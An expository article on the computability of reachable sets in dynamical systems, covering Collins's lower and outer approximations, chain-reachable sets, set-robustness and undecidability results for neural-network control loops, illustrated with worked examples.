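# Computability of reachable sets and robust computation by continuous dynamical systems

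## What it means to compute with approximate numbers and sets

Reachability analysis is the study of which states a dynamical system can enter from given starting states. Engineers use it to verify that no permitted starting state of a design ever leads to a dangerous one. Computable analysis is the mathematical study of what a digital computer can conclude about real numbers, functions and sets from approximations of them. Reachability analysis needs computable analysis because verifying a physical system involves rounded numbers and measured parameters, and the set of reachable states can jump when those numbers change slightly. Pieter Collins (2004), in *Continuity and computability of reachable sets*, proved that a computer can approximate this set from below but, in general, not from above. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Emmanuel Hainry proved that a system whose answers survive arbitrarily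 small perturbations can decide only what an ordinary computer can decide.

### A control loop and the states it can reach

Suppose a small neural network steers a cart along a rail towards a dock. Control engineers call the cart the *plant* and the network the *controller*. The system's *state* is the list of numbers that determines its future behaviour. Here we take it to be a single number x, the cart's position in metres relative to the dock. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) describes such a system with two functions. At step k, the network N computes a control input from the previous state, uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁). The plant P then maps the previous state and the input to the new state, xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ). Together, the plant and controller form a dynamical system called the *closed loop*, with the map f(x) = P(x, N(x)).

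The networks consist of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units), each of which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant and replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a network with two such neurons can output −½·max(x, 0) + ½·max(−x, 0), which equals −x/2. If the plant adds this output to the position x, the next position is f(x) = x/2. A cart released at 0.9 then moves through the positions 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and so on, and this sequence is its *trajectory*.

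Time in this example is *discrete*, meaning that it passes in steps. In *continuous* time, a differential equation ẋ = f(x) gives the velocity at each state, and a trajectory is a curve. In both cases, the *reachable set* is the set of all states that trajectories from the given initial states visit at some finite time. For a discrete loop with a set X₀ of initial states, it is the union of X₀, f(X₀), f(f(X₀)) and so on. The cart's reachable set therefore contains 0.9/2ᵏ for every k, but not 0, which the cart approaches but never reaches.

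The *Lipschitz constant* of a map f limits how fast small errors can grow along a trajectory. It is a number L such that f(x) and f(y) are never more than L times as far apart as x and y. The cart has L = ½, so an error in the release position halves at every step. With L = 4, an error of one micrometre can grow to more than a metre in ten steps. Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, because cutting off negative values never moves two points further apart and the weights limit how much each layer can stretch distances. In continuous time, a Lipschitz bound on the velocity guarantees a single trajectory from each state. Collins states a theorem in *Computable Types for Dynamic Systems* that a computer can then approximate this trajectory as closely as desired over any finite time.

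### What an algorithm can settle with exact data

Suppose for now that the weights, the plant and the initial states are exact rational numbers. A yes/no question about such loops is *decidable* if some algorithm halts on every instance with the right answer. It is *semi-decidable* if a procedure halts on every "yes" instance but may run forever on a "no" instance, and *co-semi-decidable* if the same holds with "yes" and "no" swapped. Whether a computer program ever stops is the classic example of a question that is semi-decidable but not decidable. Collins (2016) points out in *Model checking dynamic systems* that if a program stops, running it long enough proves that it does. Running a program that never stops doesn't prove that it never stops, and no other method can prove this for every such program.

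A question that is both semi-decidable and co-semi-decidable is decidable. An algorithm can run the two procedures one step at a time, in turn. Every instance is either a "yes" or a "no", so one procedure must halt, and which one halts determines the answer.

Schilling and Zimmermann ask whether a neural control loop ever takes some initial state into a target, where finitely many linear inequalities describe the initial and target states. For plants that apply one of finitely many linear rules at each step, this question is semi-decidable. An algorithm can compute all states possible after one step, then two, then three, and halt when one of these sets meets the target. The question is not decidable, even when the plant only passes the network's output on as the next state. The proof makes the network imitate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that holds a line number and two whole-number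 counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Whether such a machine ever stops is undecidable, and a network with three inputs, six hidden layers and integer weights is enough to imitate it. So no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe loop of this kind, meaning every loop that never reaches the target. Such an algorithm, run alongside the one that detects when a loop reaches the target, would make the question decidable.

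One might object that the two counters grow without limit, which the state of a real cart does not.

Confining the state to a bounded region does not help, however, because a single number between 0 and 1 can encode an unlimited memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite control and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, store a tape of 0s and 1s in the base-4 digits of a real number, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, an encoding that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. The tape 0, 1, 1, … becomes 0.133… in base 4. Plain binary fails because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are different tapes but the same number, and because the first binary digit jumps at 1/2, whereas ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, numbers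 with leading digit 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those with leading digit 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. A continuous function that equals 0 up to 1/2, rises linearly to 1 at 5/6 and stays at 1 from there therefore reads the first symbol without error. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the leading digit deletes that symbol, and adding a digit and dividing by 4 puts a new one in front. Two such numbers, one for the tape on each side of the head, are enough to simulate the head's movement. Bournez and colleagues use these operations to build a network with at most four neurons per layer that simulates a given Turing machine when iterated, with the state always inside a bounded cube. Reachability for such networks is undecidable when the number of steps is unbounded.

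The encoding uses every digit of the stored number, so an error of about two trillionths is enough to flip the twentieth cell of the tape, and each deletion of a leading digit multiplies the error by four. Bournez and colleagues note that their simulation theorem does not establish robustness, because it requires an exact encoding. So an engineer with measured parameters cannot know what to expect from the undecidability of exact reachability alone, and needs a model of computation with approximate inputs.

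### Names, and machines that never stop

Most real numbers have no finite description. Computable analysis therefore works with a *name* of a number, an infinite list of increasingly accurate finite approximations that together determine it. A convenient name for x is a list of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … with |x − qₖ| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ. The error bound is essential because if a list converges at an unknown rate, no finite part of it gives any information about the limit.

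Decimal digits fail as an alternative, as Collins shows with the product 3 × 0.333…. If a 2 appears later in the input, the product is less than 1 and its expansion must begin with 0, but if a 4 appears, the product is more than 1 and the expansion must begin with 1. As long as the 3s continue, a machine cannot write even the first digit of the answer. Signed digits solve this problem by letting a later negative digit correct an earlier one, and lists of rationals also solve it.

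The choice of naming scheme does not affect what is computable, provided that the scheme lets a machine do arithmetic, confirm strict inequalities between numbers, and compute limits whose rate of convergence it is given. A machine can translate names from any such scheme into names from any other. Hertling published this theorem in 1999, and Collins (2020) presents it in *Computable analysis with applications to dynamic systems*.

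A *type-two machine*, which computes on names, is a Turing machine with separate tapes for input, output and scratch work. It reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, and it can never revise an output symbol. A computation is valid only if it runs forever and keeps producing output. Someone who needs six correct digits can stop reading after six, because the machine can't change them later. A function is *computable* if some type-two machine turns any name of an input into a name of the corresponding output.

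Functions and sets also have names. Collins names a continuous function f by a list of all pairs (I, J) of boxes with rational corners such that f maps all of I, including its edges, into J. For example, a name of the cart's loop eventually includes the fact that every position between 0.4 and 0.5 leads to one between 0.19 and 0.26. Software that evaluates a neural network on intervals of inputs, rounding outwards, produces facts of this form.

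This model gives the verifier more information than it would have in practice. The measured mass of a cart, for example, comes with a fixed error, so the verifier has only the beginning of a name. Anything that is impossible with the full name is also impossible with part of it, but a computation that succeeds in the model may need more digits than the instruments supply.

### Why a computable function must be continuous

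Type-two machines can compute only continuous functions, because each piece of output appears after finitely many steps and so depends on only finitely many pieces of input.

Suppose a machine computes f, and fix a point x and an accuracy 2⁻ⁿ. We give the machine a name of x that is twice as accurate as required, so that |x − qₖ| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ for every k. The machine eventually writes a rational number rₙ with |f(x) − rₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, having read only finitely many entries, say q₀ to qₘ₋₁. Now take any point y within 2⁻ᵐ of x at which f is defined. For each k < m, the distance from y to qₖ is at most 2⁻ᵐ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 2⁻ᵏ, so these m entries also begin a name of y. Given such a name, the machine writes the same rₙ, so rₙ must also be within 2⁻ⁿ of f(y). Hence f(x) and f(y) differ by at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. Since n was arbitrary, f is continuous at x.

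Every computable function is continuous. Collins calls this result the basis of the main uncomputability theorems, since it implies that no machine can compute a function with a jump. The converse is nearly true. *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (2016) states that a machine can compute any continuous function on infinite sequences of 0s and 1s if it has a suitable oracle, an extra source of data fixed in advance.

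No machine can correctly answer "is x > 0?" for every x, because the answer jumps from "no" to "yes" at 0. A machine can still confirm that x > 0 whenever this is true. It reads the entries qₖ one by one and answers "yes" as soon as it finds qₖ > 2⁻ᵏ, which proves x > 0. If x is positive, this happens at the latest when 2⁻ᵏ drops below x/2. If x is negative, the machine can likewise answer "no" once it finds qₖ < −2⁻ᵏ. At x = 0 the correct answer is "no", but the machine can never give it. If it answered "no" after reading m zeros, it would also wrongly answer "no" for the positive number 2⁻ᵐ, which has a name beginning with the same m zeros.

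A machine given approximations to x can confirm x > 0 whenever it is true, but cannot refute it when x = 0. The test becomes computable if the machine is allowed not to answer. Collins uses an output type with two values, "true" and "don't know", where "don't know" stands for a computation that never halts. Weakening the output in this way makes the discontinuous problem continuous. It also lets machines compute partial information about sets that no machine can approximate completely.

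### Approximating a set from below and from outside

A set in ordinary space is *compact* if it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The cart's reachable set is missing only the limit 0, and adding 0 makes it compact. The resulting set is called the *closure* of the reachable set. Collins works with closures because no approximation, however fine, can distinguish a set from its closure.

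We can describe a compact set with finite data by dividing the space into a grid of small cells and listing some of them. The list is a *lower approximation* if every listed cell provably lies close to the set, though the cells may miss much of it. It is an *outer approximation* if the cells together provably contain the whole set, though they may also contain many points outside it.

Suppose that the cart's rail is divided into cells 0.25 metres long and that the verifier can evaluate the loop only with an error of up to 0.01 per step. Three steps of computation place the states 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225 safely inside three different cells, which form a lower approximation. The outer approximation has to cover infinitely many later states. The verifier can cover them all with the interval from −0.05 to 0.25, because the loop sends every position in that interval to another position in it, even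 with the error.

| Cell (metres) | Part of the completed set in it | In the lower approximation | In the outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 to −0.25 | nothing | no | no |
| −0.25 to 0 | the limit 0, on the edge | no | yes |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.225, 0.1125, … and 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | nothing | no | no |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The point 0 lies on the edge between two cells. Approximate data are never enough to determine which of two neighbouring cells a point on their common edge belongs to, just as they are never enough to determine whether x > 0 when x = 0. Collins avoids this question by surrounding each cell with a block made up of the cell and its neighbours. A machine with a full name of the set then runs two tests on every cell. The first confirms that the set enters the interior of the block, and the second confirms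 that the set misses the cell. At least one test succeeds for each cell, so the machine always reaches a decision. It keeps the cell if the first test succeeds and drops it if the second does. If both would succeed, either decision is harmless. The cells it keeps contain the whole set and lie within two cell widths of it.

An outer approximation can certify safety. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes how to do this for loops with a neural controller over a limited time, by finding a set that contains every reachable state and does not overlap the set of erroneous states. If the two sets overlap, the test is inconclusive, because the overlapping part may contain no reachable state. For example, if there is a wall at 0.95, every position from 0.95 upwards is unsafe. The outer approximation above extends to 1 and overlaps the unsafe region, although the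 cart never goes beyond 0.9. With cells a quarter as long and a correspondingly accurate computation, the last cell runs from 0.875 to 0.9375. This is below the wall, so the verifier has proved safety.

Lower approximations instead certify that the loop reaches some region. Suppose a loading zone extends from 0.2 to 0.6. The cart provably appears somewhere in the cell from 0.25 to 0.50, and the zone contains that whole cell, so the cart reaches the zone. If the data show only that a state lies near a cell, the zone must also contain the margin around the cell. A lower approximation never certifies safety, because further computation may always add another cell.

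All of this concerns what follows from approximations alone. If the wall is moved to 0, so that every position x ≤ 0 is unsafe, the exact formula xₖ = 0.9/2ᵏ shows that the cart never reaches an unsafe position. No machine that receives only a name of the loop can certify this, because any finite part of the name also fits the loop x/2 − δ if δ > 0 is small enough. In that loop, the cart crosses 0 as it approaches −2δ.

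Collins makes the same reservation about his own negative results: for systems with an exact description, such as polynomials with rational coefficients, it may be possible to determine the reachable set even where approximation fails. He adds that some reachability questions may be answerable by algorithm only approximately, not exactly. Given only a name of a function, no program can decide in general whether the function is a polynomial with rational coefficients, so the user has to supply that information before the program can use algebra. Testing for zero is also difficult for exact methods. A computer algebra system can recognise that sin(3π) is zero, but in 2016 Collins listed as an open problem whether any algorithm can determine if a given number built from rationals and elementary functions is zero.

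## Why reachable sets can be approximated from below but not from above

The cart in the docking example halves every error, so a slightly wrong map still gives almost the right reachable set. In other loops an error of any size, however small, can greatly enlarge what the loop reaches. Collins opens his 2004 report, which became a journal article in 2005, with a family of such maps on the number line:

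f(x) = ε + x + x² − 9x⁴

Here ε is a small constant that the verifier can measure but never know exactly. Each map is f₀ + ε, where f₀ is the map with ε = 0, so ε is a constant error added at every step.

### How the reachable set jumps

A *fixed point* is a state that the map sends to itself. The fixed points of f₀ are the solutions of x² − 9x⁴ = 0, which are −1/3, 0 and 1/3. At −1/3 the map has slope 5/3, so nearby states move away, and at 1/3 it has slope 1/3, so nearby states move closer. At 0 the slope is exactly 1, and the graph of f₀ touches the diagonal y = x from above without crossing it. An arbitrarily small downward shift of the graph produces two fixed points near 0, and an arbitrarily small upward shift leaves none there.

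Collins starts the loop at −1/4 in *On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets*. Under f₀ the state moves through −0.25, −0.223, −0.195, −0.170, −0.149 and so on. It keeps moving right because x² − 9x⁴ is positive between −1/3 and 0. It never passes 0, because f₀ is increasing in this range and f₀(0) = 0, so negative states stay negative. The trajectory therefore approaches 0, but slowly, and is still about 0.001 away after a thousand steps.

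With ε = −0.0001 there are fixed points near −0.01 and 0.01, and the trajectory approaches the lower one. With ε = 0.0001 there is no fixed point near 0, and every step from a state between −1/3 and 1/3 moves the trajectory at least ε to the right. The distance from −1/4 to 1/3 is 7/12, so the trajectory passes 1/3 after at most 7/(12ε) steps, then approaches a fixed point near 0.3335.

The passage takes far fewer steps than this bound. Near 0 the term 9x⁴ is negligible, and each step has length about ε + x². If we treat the number of steps as a continuous time t, the position satisfies dx/dt = ε + x², whose solution is x = √ε · tan(√ε · t). The tangent runs from −∞ to +∞ as its argument grows by π, so the loop takes about π/√ε steps to pass the bottleneck at 0.

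| ε | Limit of the trajectory from −0.25 | Steps needed to pass 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | about −0.01 | never passes |
| 0 | 0 | never passes |
| 0.000001 | about 0.3333 | about 3,140 |
| 0.0001 | about 0.3335 | about 312 |

At ε = 10⁻¹² the loop is still below 0 after a million steps, and it takes more than three million to get close to 1/3. For every small positive ε the reachable set contains states near 1/3, but for ε = 0 it contains no state above 0. In his formal proof, Collins uses the interval between the lowest fixed point and 0 as the initial set. At ε = 0 the reachable set is that interval, and for positive ε it is about twice as long.

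### Why approximation from below always succeeds

A small change in ε only slightly changes the state after any fixed number of steps, but the reachable set jumps because the number of steps has no limit. Approximation from below avoids this difficulty because it relies only on states that the loop reaches after finitely many steps.

To describe a closed set from below, Collins lists all *open* boxes (boxes without their edges) that have rational corners and contain a point of the set. Suppose a machine receives such a list for the set X₀ of initial states, along with a name of a continuous map f. As before, this name contains every pair (I, J) such that f maps the box I, including its edges, into the box J. The machine can then produce a list for f(X₀) by writing J whenever it finds (I, J) in the name of f and I in the list for X₀.

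Each box J that the machine writes is correct, because I contains some x in X₀ and f(x) lies in J. The machine also eventually writes every correct box. If J contains f(x) for some x in X₀, then by continuity f maps some small box I around x, including its edges, into J. The pair (I, J) is in the name of f and I is in the list for X₀, so the machine eventually finds both and writes J.

Applying the same procedure to its own output gives lists for f(f(X₀)), f(f(f(X₀))) and so on. A single machine can produce all these lists by switching between them, copying every box it finds to one combined list. An open box meets a union of sets exactly when it meets at least one of them, and it meets the closure of a set exactly when it meets the set. The combined list therefore describes the closure of the reachable set from below.

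Collins proves this for a wider class of loops, in which a disturbance or a free control input allows several next states. He writes F(x) for the set of possible next states from x. The proof requires F to be *lower semicontinuous*, which means that if F(x) contains a state in an open box, then F(y) also contains a state in that box for every y close enough to x.

The machine can therefore list boxes until one lies inside an open target region, which confirms that the loop reaches that region. But we cannot tell from the list when it is nearly complete. At ε = 10⁻¹², the first million steps of the loop yield only boxes around states below 0, just as they do at ε = 0.

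### Why the jump rules out approximation from outside

Suppose some machine could produce outer approximations of any accuracy for every continuous map and every compact set of initial states. We give it a name of f₀ and the initial state −1/4. The closure of the reachable set lies between −0.25 and 0, so the machine must eventually output an outer approximation that lies entirely below 0.1.

By then the machine has read only finitely many pairs (I, J) from the name of f₀. For each pair, f₀ maps the closure of I to a compact set inside the open box J, so this set lies a positive distance from the complement of J. Since there are only finitely many pairs, f₀ + ε also maps the closure of each I into its J when ε > 0 is small enough. Some name of f₀ + ε therefore begins with the same pairs. Given that name, the machine writes the same outer approximation, which is wrong because the trajectory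 of f₀ + ε goes on to 1/3.

More computing power would not help, because the data the machine has read fit both maps. A correct outer approximation has to allow for every map that fits the data so far. This suggests computing a larger set that already includes the points that small errors can make reachable.

### States that a loop can reach with arbitrarily small errors

Collins takes this larger set from the work of Charles Conley. An *ε-chain* is a finite list of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that starts in X₀ and in which each xₖ₊₁ is less than ε away from f(xₖ). It is a trajectory of a loop in which each step may have a different error smaller than ε. A state is *chain-reachable* if, for every ε > 0, some ε-chain ends at it. The *chain-reachable set* consists of all such states.

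The chain-reachable set contains the reachable set, since a trajectory without errors is an ε-chain for every ε. It also contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points, because a chain to a nearby point becomes a chain to the limit when its last state is changed slightly.

For f₀ and the initial state −1/4, the chain-reachable set consists of the trajectory and the whole interval from 0 to 1/3. If we trace a state y strictly between 0 and 1/3 backwards under f₀, its earlier states approach 0 from above. The trajectory from −1/4 approaches 0 from below, so eventually one small error is enough to jump from the trajectory to one of these earlier states. From there the loop reaches y without further error. States above 1/3 are not chain-reachable, because f₀ moves them back towards 1/3 and errors of size ε can keep the loop only about 1.5ε above 1/3.

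The closure of the reachable set, by contrast, contains only the trajectory and 0. The two sets differ by the interval (0, 1/3], which is exactly the region the loop escapes into when ε becomes positive.

### Certificates that enclose the chain-reachable set

The definition of the chain-reachable set involves infinitely many error sizes and chains of every length, so it does not give an algorithm. Collins finds an equivalent description that does. A set U is *open* if each of its points has some room around it inside U. Write cl U for its closure, and call a bounded open set U a *certificate* if it contains X₀ and satisfies

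f(cl U) ⊂ U,

meaning that f sends every point of the closure of U into U itself. For loops with several possible next states, the condition is F(cl U) ⊂ U.

For example, let ε = −0.0001 and U be the interval between −0.26 and 0. The map is increasing there, so we only need to check the endpoints. It sends −0.26 to about −0.2336 and 0 to −0.0001, both inside U. For ε = 0 the same interval fails, because f₀(0) = 0 is not in U. The interval between −0.26 and 0.34 works instead, since f₀ sends its endpoints to about −0.2335 and 0.3353.

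Collins proves that if the chain-reachable set is compact, it is the intersection of all certificates. The proof has two parts.

*Every certificate contains the chain-reachable set.* Because U is bounded, cl U is compact, and so is f(cl U), since f is continuous. This image lies inside the open set U, so it is some distance η > 0 from the outside of U. An ε-chain with ε < η starts in U, and whenever its current state is in U, its next state is less than η from f(cl U) and so is also in U. The chain therefore never leaves U, and every chain-reachable state lies in U.

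*Certificates come arbitrarily close to the chain-reachable set.* Let K be the chain-reachable set and V any bounded open set containing K. We need a certificate inside V.

We first show that chains with small enough errors stay inside V. The map sends K into K, because one more step without error extends any chain. By continuity, there is an open set W around K, with its closure inside V, such that f(cl W) also lies in V. If a chain with small errors leaves W, its first state outside W therefore lies in the shell between W and the edge of V. If chains with arbitrarily small errors left W, these first states would accumulate at some point of the shell or its boundary, because the shell with its boundary is compact. That point would be chain-reachable, but every chain-reachable state lies in W. So for some ε > 0, no ε-chain leaves W.

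The certificate U is the set of all states reachable by chains that start within δ of X₀ and have errors below δ, for some δ > 0. Fitzsimmons and Liu (2020), in *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, prove that inaccurate starts do not enlarge the chain-reachable set. If δ is small enough, continuity keeps the effect of the starting error after one step below ε/2, and an ε-chain from X₀ can include this effect in the error of its first step. So U lies inside V for small δ.

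U contains X₀, and it is open because moving the last state of a chain slightly gives another permitted chain. Let x be any point of cl U. Some point x′ of U is close enough to x that f(x) is less than δ away from f(x′). A chain that reaches x′ can therefore continue to f(x), so f(x) is in U. Hence f(cl U) ⊂ U.

### From certificates to an algorithm

A machine can search for certificates because it only has to consider finite unions of rational boxes. Inside any certificate U, the sets X₀ and f(cl U) are compact, so finitely many rational boxes cover both without leaving U, and the union of these boxes is again a certificate. To confirm this, the machine only has to check finitely many facts of the form "f maps this box into that union of boxes". Each such fact, if true, follows from some finite part of the name of f. The machine can therefore list all certificates made of finitely many boxes.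 The intersection of two certificates is also a certificate, so the machine can keep tightening its outer approximation, which converges to the chain-reachable set.

A computer program can search for certificates on a grid. It starts with a list of all cells that touch X₀. For each listed cell, it computes a box that contains the cell's image, rounding outwards, and adds every cell that touches this box. It stops when there are no new cells to add, which must happen if the list stays in a bounded region. The interior of the union of the listed cells is a certificate because it contains the image of every listed cell.

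Using the grid is equivalent to allowing an error in each step. Suppose the loop has one state variable, the cells have width h, and f has Lipschitz constant L. The image of a cell then has width at most Lh, and the cells that touch it extend at most h beyond it. The program therefore allows an error of up to (L + 1)h plus rounding in each step. Halving h and rounding more finely roughly halves this error, so the approximation shrinks towards the chain-reachable set.

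For f₀, the list of cells extends past 0 however fine the grid is. The image of the cell just left of 0 ends at 0 and so touches the cell on the right. The image of this right-hand cell reaches slightly beyond the cell's right edge, so the list spreads on towards 1/3. At ε = −0.0001, with cells 0.01 wide and a cell edge at 0, the image of the cell just left of 0 ends at −0.0001. If the program evaluates the map at the ends of each cell with an error below 0.0001, the list never passes 0.

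A certificate U proves safety if it lies inside the set of safe states, because the loop then never leaves the safe states, whatever the number of steps. Anyone who receives U can check this without repeating the search. The proof also covers loops with small errors, because there is a gap between f(cl U) and the outside of U. For example, the interval from −0.26 to 0.34 remains a certificate for f₀ + ε for every ε from −0.02 to 0.0046, so one can prove that the loop stays below 0.34 without knowing the sign of ε.

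To check whether the loop stays below 0.1, we can search for a certificate that it does and, in parallel, for a state above 0.1. If ε = −0.0001, the search for a certificate succeeds. If ε = 0.0001, the search for a state above 0.1 succeeds after about 300 steps of the loop. If ε = 0, both searches run forever. The loop does stay below 0.1, but every certificate has to contain the interval from 0 to 1/3, which includes states above 0.1.

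Compactness matters because, without it, errors can carry the loop arbitrarily far out. Collins gives an example in which the loop starts at 0. From a positive state x it may stay at x or return to 0, and from any other state it moves to 0. Small errors let it drift to the right without limit, so every state from 0 upwards is chain-reachable. Now suppose an additional transition leads from near some distant state a back to states between −1 and 0. These states are then chain-reachable as well. However large a region the machine has examined, such a transition could lie beyond it, so the machine can never exclude the states between −1 and 0. Collins (2007), in *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets*, explains that no finite stage of a computation covers an unbounded chain-reachable set, so none can prove any state unreachable. The problem does not arise if all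 the loop's states, including those that small errors produce, lie in a fixed bounded region.

### When the lower and outer approximations meet

A machine can thus approximate the closure of the reachable set from below and the chain-reachable set from above. A system is *set-robust* if these two sets are equal. The cart is set-robust, since small errors add only the limit 0 to its trajectory. The map f₀ with initial state −1/4 is not set-robust, but f₀ + ε is for every small nonzero ε.

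If a system is set-robust and its chain-reachable set is compact, the machine can compute the reachable set to any accuracy. It runs the lower and outer approximations until the outer one lies within the desired distance of the lower one. The verifier need not know in advance that the system is set-robust, because the machine can detect when the approximations are close enough. If the system is not set-robust, some gap always remains, and the machine never stops for accuracies finer than that gap.

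Fitzsimmons and Liu give an equivalent condition for set-robustness when the space is compact and there is a single initial state. For every distance η > 0, there must be an error size δ > 0 such that the δ-perturbed system stays within η of the exact reachable set. So if a set-robust loop stays more than η away from every unsafe state, it remains safe under errors of size δ. The quartic map f₀ does not meet this condition for η = 0.1, because the loop can reach 1/3 however small δ is.

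Some safety questions cannot be settled even when a system is set-robust. When the wall is at 0, no certificate proves the cart safe, because every certificate contains the limit 0. A machine that can compute the reachable set to any accuracy still cannot determine whether its closure touches the unsafe region or only comes very close.

Collins also proves the converse, that a machine can compute the closure of the reachable set from approximate data only if the system is set-robust. To prove this, he compares the system with slightly enlarged versions. For a map f, let Fₙ(x) be the set of states within 1/n of f(x). A trajectory of Fₙ can move to any of these states at each step, so it can follow every chain with errors below 1/n. The reachable set of Fₙ therefore contains the chain-reachable set of f.

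Suppose that a machine reads a name of f and writes the true statement "the reachable set does not meet this closed box". It has used only finitely many facts about f, and each leaves some room for error, so they all hold for Fₙ too if n is large enough. The machine would therefore write the same statement about Fₙ. That statement must also be true, so the box contains no state that Fₙ can reach, and hence no chain-reachable state of f. This applies to every box that the machine excludes, so its outer approximations always contain the chain-reachable set.

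One might object that the verifier knows the loop to be deterministic, while Fₙ allows many next states.

The conclusion holds despite this objection. Take any chain with errors below ε that leads to some state y. If it visits a state twice, we can cut out the part in between, so we may assume all its states are different. We can then change f by less than ε everywhere, keeping it continuous, so that the new map sends each state of the chain exactly to the next one. This deterministic map reaches y, and for small ε it fits the finite data the machine has read. The new map may be steeper than f, so a verifier who also has a bound on the slope might exclude it. But in the quartic example, the maps f₀ + ε have the same slope as f₀ at every point, so a slope bound that allows f₀ cannot exclude them.

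### What the theorem means for a single system

We can determine the reachable set of f₀, even though "computable only if set-robust" may seem to rule this out. As shown above, the set's closure consists of the trajectory from −1/4 and the limit 0. A short program can print outer approximations of any accuracy by computing the first k states exactly and covering all later ones with the interval from the last computed state to 0.

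This program works because its programmer knew that ε = 0 and proved that the trajectory stays below 0. The theorem concerns a machine that receives only a name of the map and whose outer approximations are correct for every map it might receive. No such machine can succeed at f₀. Treating f₀ as a special case does not help, because the machine would have to identify f₀ from a finite part of its name, which cannot show that ε is exactly 0. Assuming that ε = 0 could lead the machine to classify an unsafe loop as safe.

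The halting problem has the same feature. Collins notes that a program consisting only of an endless empty loop clearly never stops. But a program is a finite text, so a machine can read all of it and compare it with known examples. It cannot do this with the name of a map, which is infinitely long.

An exact solution may also have little practical use. Collins (2007) warns that when approximate methods fail, the problem is not robust, and results from exact methods may not be physically meaningful. At ε = 0, the exact answer is that the loop never passes 0. An engineer who has measured ε as 0 to within one millionth should not rely on that answer, because the loop may pass 0 within a few thousand steps.

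### The best outer approximation that data allow

The proof with enlarged systems applies to every machine whose outer approximations are always correct, so any outer approximation that such a machine computes from names must contain the chain-reachable set. When this set is compact, a machine can also approximate it as closely as desired, so no better outer approximation can be computed. The 2007 paper proves that the compact chain-reachable set is the *limit superior* of the reachable sets of nearby systems. A state belongs to it if and only if systems with initial sets, both arbitrarily close to the given ones, reach states arbitrarily close to that state.

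The proof also shows what a verifier can conclude from a fixed amount of data. Suppose that finitely many cells cover the space and that the verifier has, for each cell, a region containing its image, as well as a region containing X₀. It starts with the region containing X₀ and repeatedly adds the image region of every cell that touches the set collected so far, until nothing changes. Collins shows that the final region is the union of the reachable sets of all systems that fit the data, including systems with several possible next states. Removing any part of it would therefore give a wrong answer for some system that fits the data. Collins concludes that a tool that encloses the reachable sets of nonlinear systems can do no better than approximate the chain-reachable set. Better numerical methods can bring a tool closer to this limit, but going beyond it requires additional knowledge about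 the system, such as an exact formula.

*Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) extends the idea of a best robust approximation to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

A designer may also want to know from which initial states the loop stays safe forever. Collins calls the set of these states the *invariance kernel* of the safe set. Unlike with reachable sets, a machine can approximate the kernel of a compact safe set from outside, because if the loop leaves the safe set, the machine can detect this after finitely many steps. But the designer needs an approximation from inside, which contains only initial states that are certainly safe. The best one that a machine can compute is the *robust invariance kernel*, the union of all compact sets that lie in the interior of the safe set and that the map sends into their own interiors.

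For f₀ the difference is as large as possible. Let the safe set be [−1/3, 0.1]. The loop stays safe forever exactly when its initial state is in [−1/3, 0]. The robust invariance kernel, however, is empty, because any nonempty compact set C strictly between −1/3 and 0.1 has a largest element m with f₀(m) ≥ m, so f₀(m) cannot lie in the interior of C. Any positive ε eventually drives the loop out of the safe set from every initial state in [−1/3, 0], so approximate data cannot prove any of these states safe.

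## Continuous time, switching controllers and discontinuity

Most physical plants move continuously instead of in steps. The results for maps carry over to a differential equation ẋ = f(x) if f is Lipschitz. They carry over only in part when a controller switches abruptly between actions, because the state can jump after a finite time.

### From differential equations to maps

The *time-t flow* Φₜ is the map that sends each state to the state the system reaches t seconds later. If the cart's velocity is ẋ = −x, for example, Φ₁ divides every position by e ≈ 2.718.

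A computer can approximate Φₜ by Euler steps, repeatedly evaluating the velocity and moving the state in a straight line for a short time h. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and the speed never exceeds M. During one step the true velocity stays within LMh of the value used, so the step adds an error of at most LMh²/2. The flow stretches errors by a factor of at most e^(Lt) over time t. Summing over all steps gives a total error of at most (Mh/2)(e^(Lt) − 1). If the computed velocity is accurate only to within δ, this adds at most (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1). Given L and M, a computer can therefore choose h and δ in advance to achieve any desired accuracy.

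Puri, Varaiya and Borkar (1995), in *ϵ-approximation of differential inclusions*, gave a method that also covers uncertain velocities. A *differential inclusion* ẋ ∈ F(x) allows any velocity in a set F(x), so it can model the effect of wind or an unknown load. If F is Lipschitz, their method approximates the set of states reached after time t as closely as desired. Collins and Lygeros, in *Computability of finite-time reachable sets for hybrid systems*, restate the result in terms of names. They assume that the machine is given the Lipschitz constant and that each F(x) is compact and *convex* (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). Their proof replaces F and the initial set with finite unions of rational boxes, so that a computer can carry out each Euler step exactly, and then refines the boxes.

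Reachability over unlimited time now reduces to iterating the map Φₜ, because any length of time is a whole number of periods of length t plus a remainder shorter than t. We find all reachable states by applying Φₜ repeatedly and then following the flow for at most t from each resulting state. Collins computes this last stretch by enlarging the set of allowed velocities to include 0 and everything between 0 and the original velocities. The enlarged system can slow down or pause, so at time t it can be in any state that the original system reaches by then.

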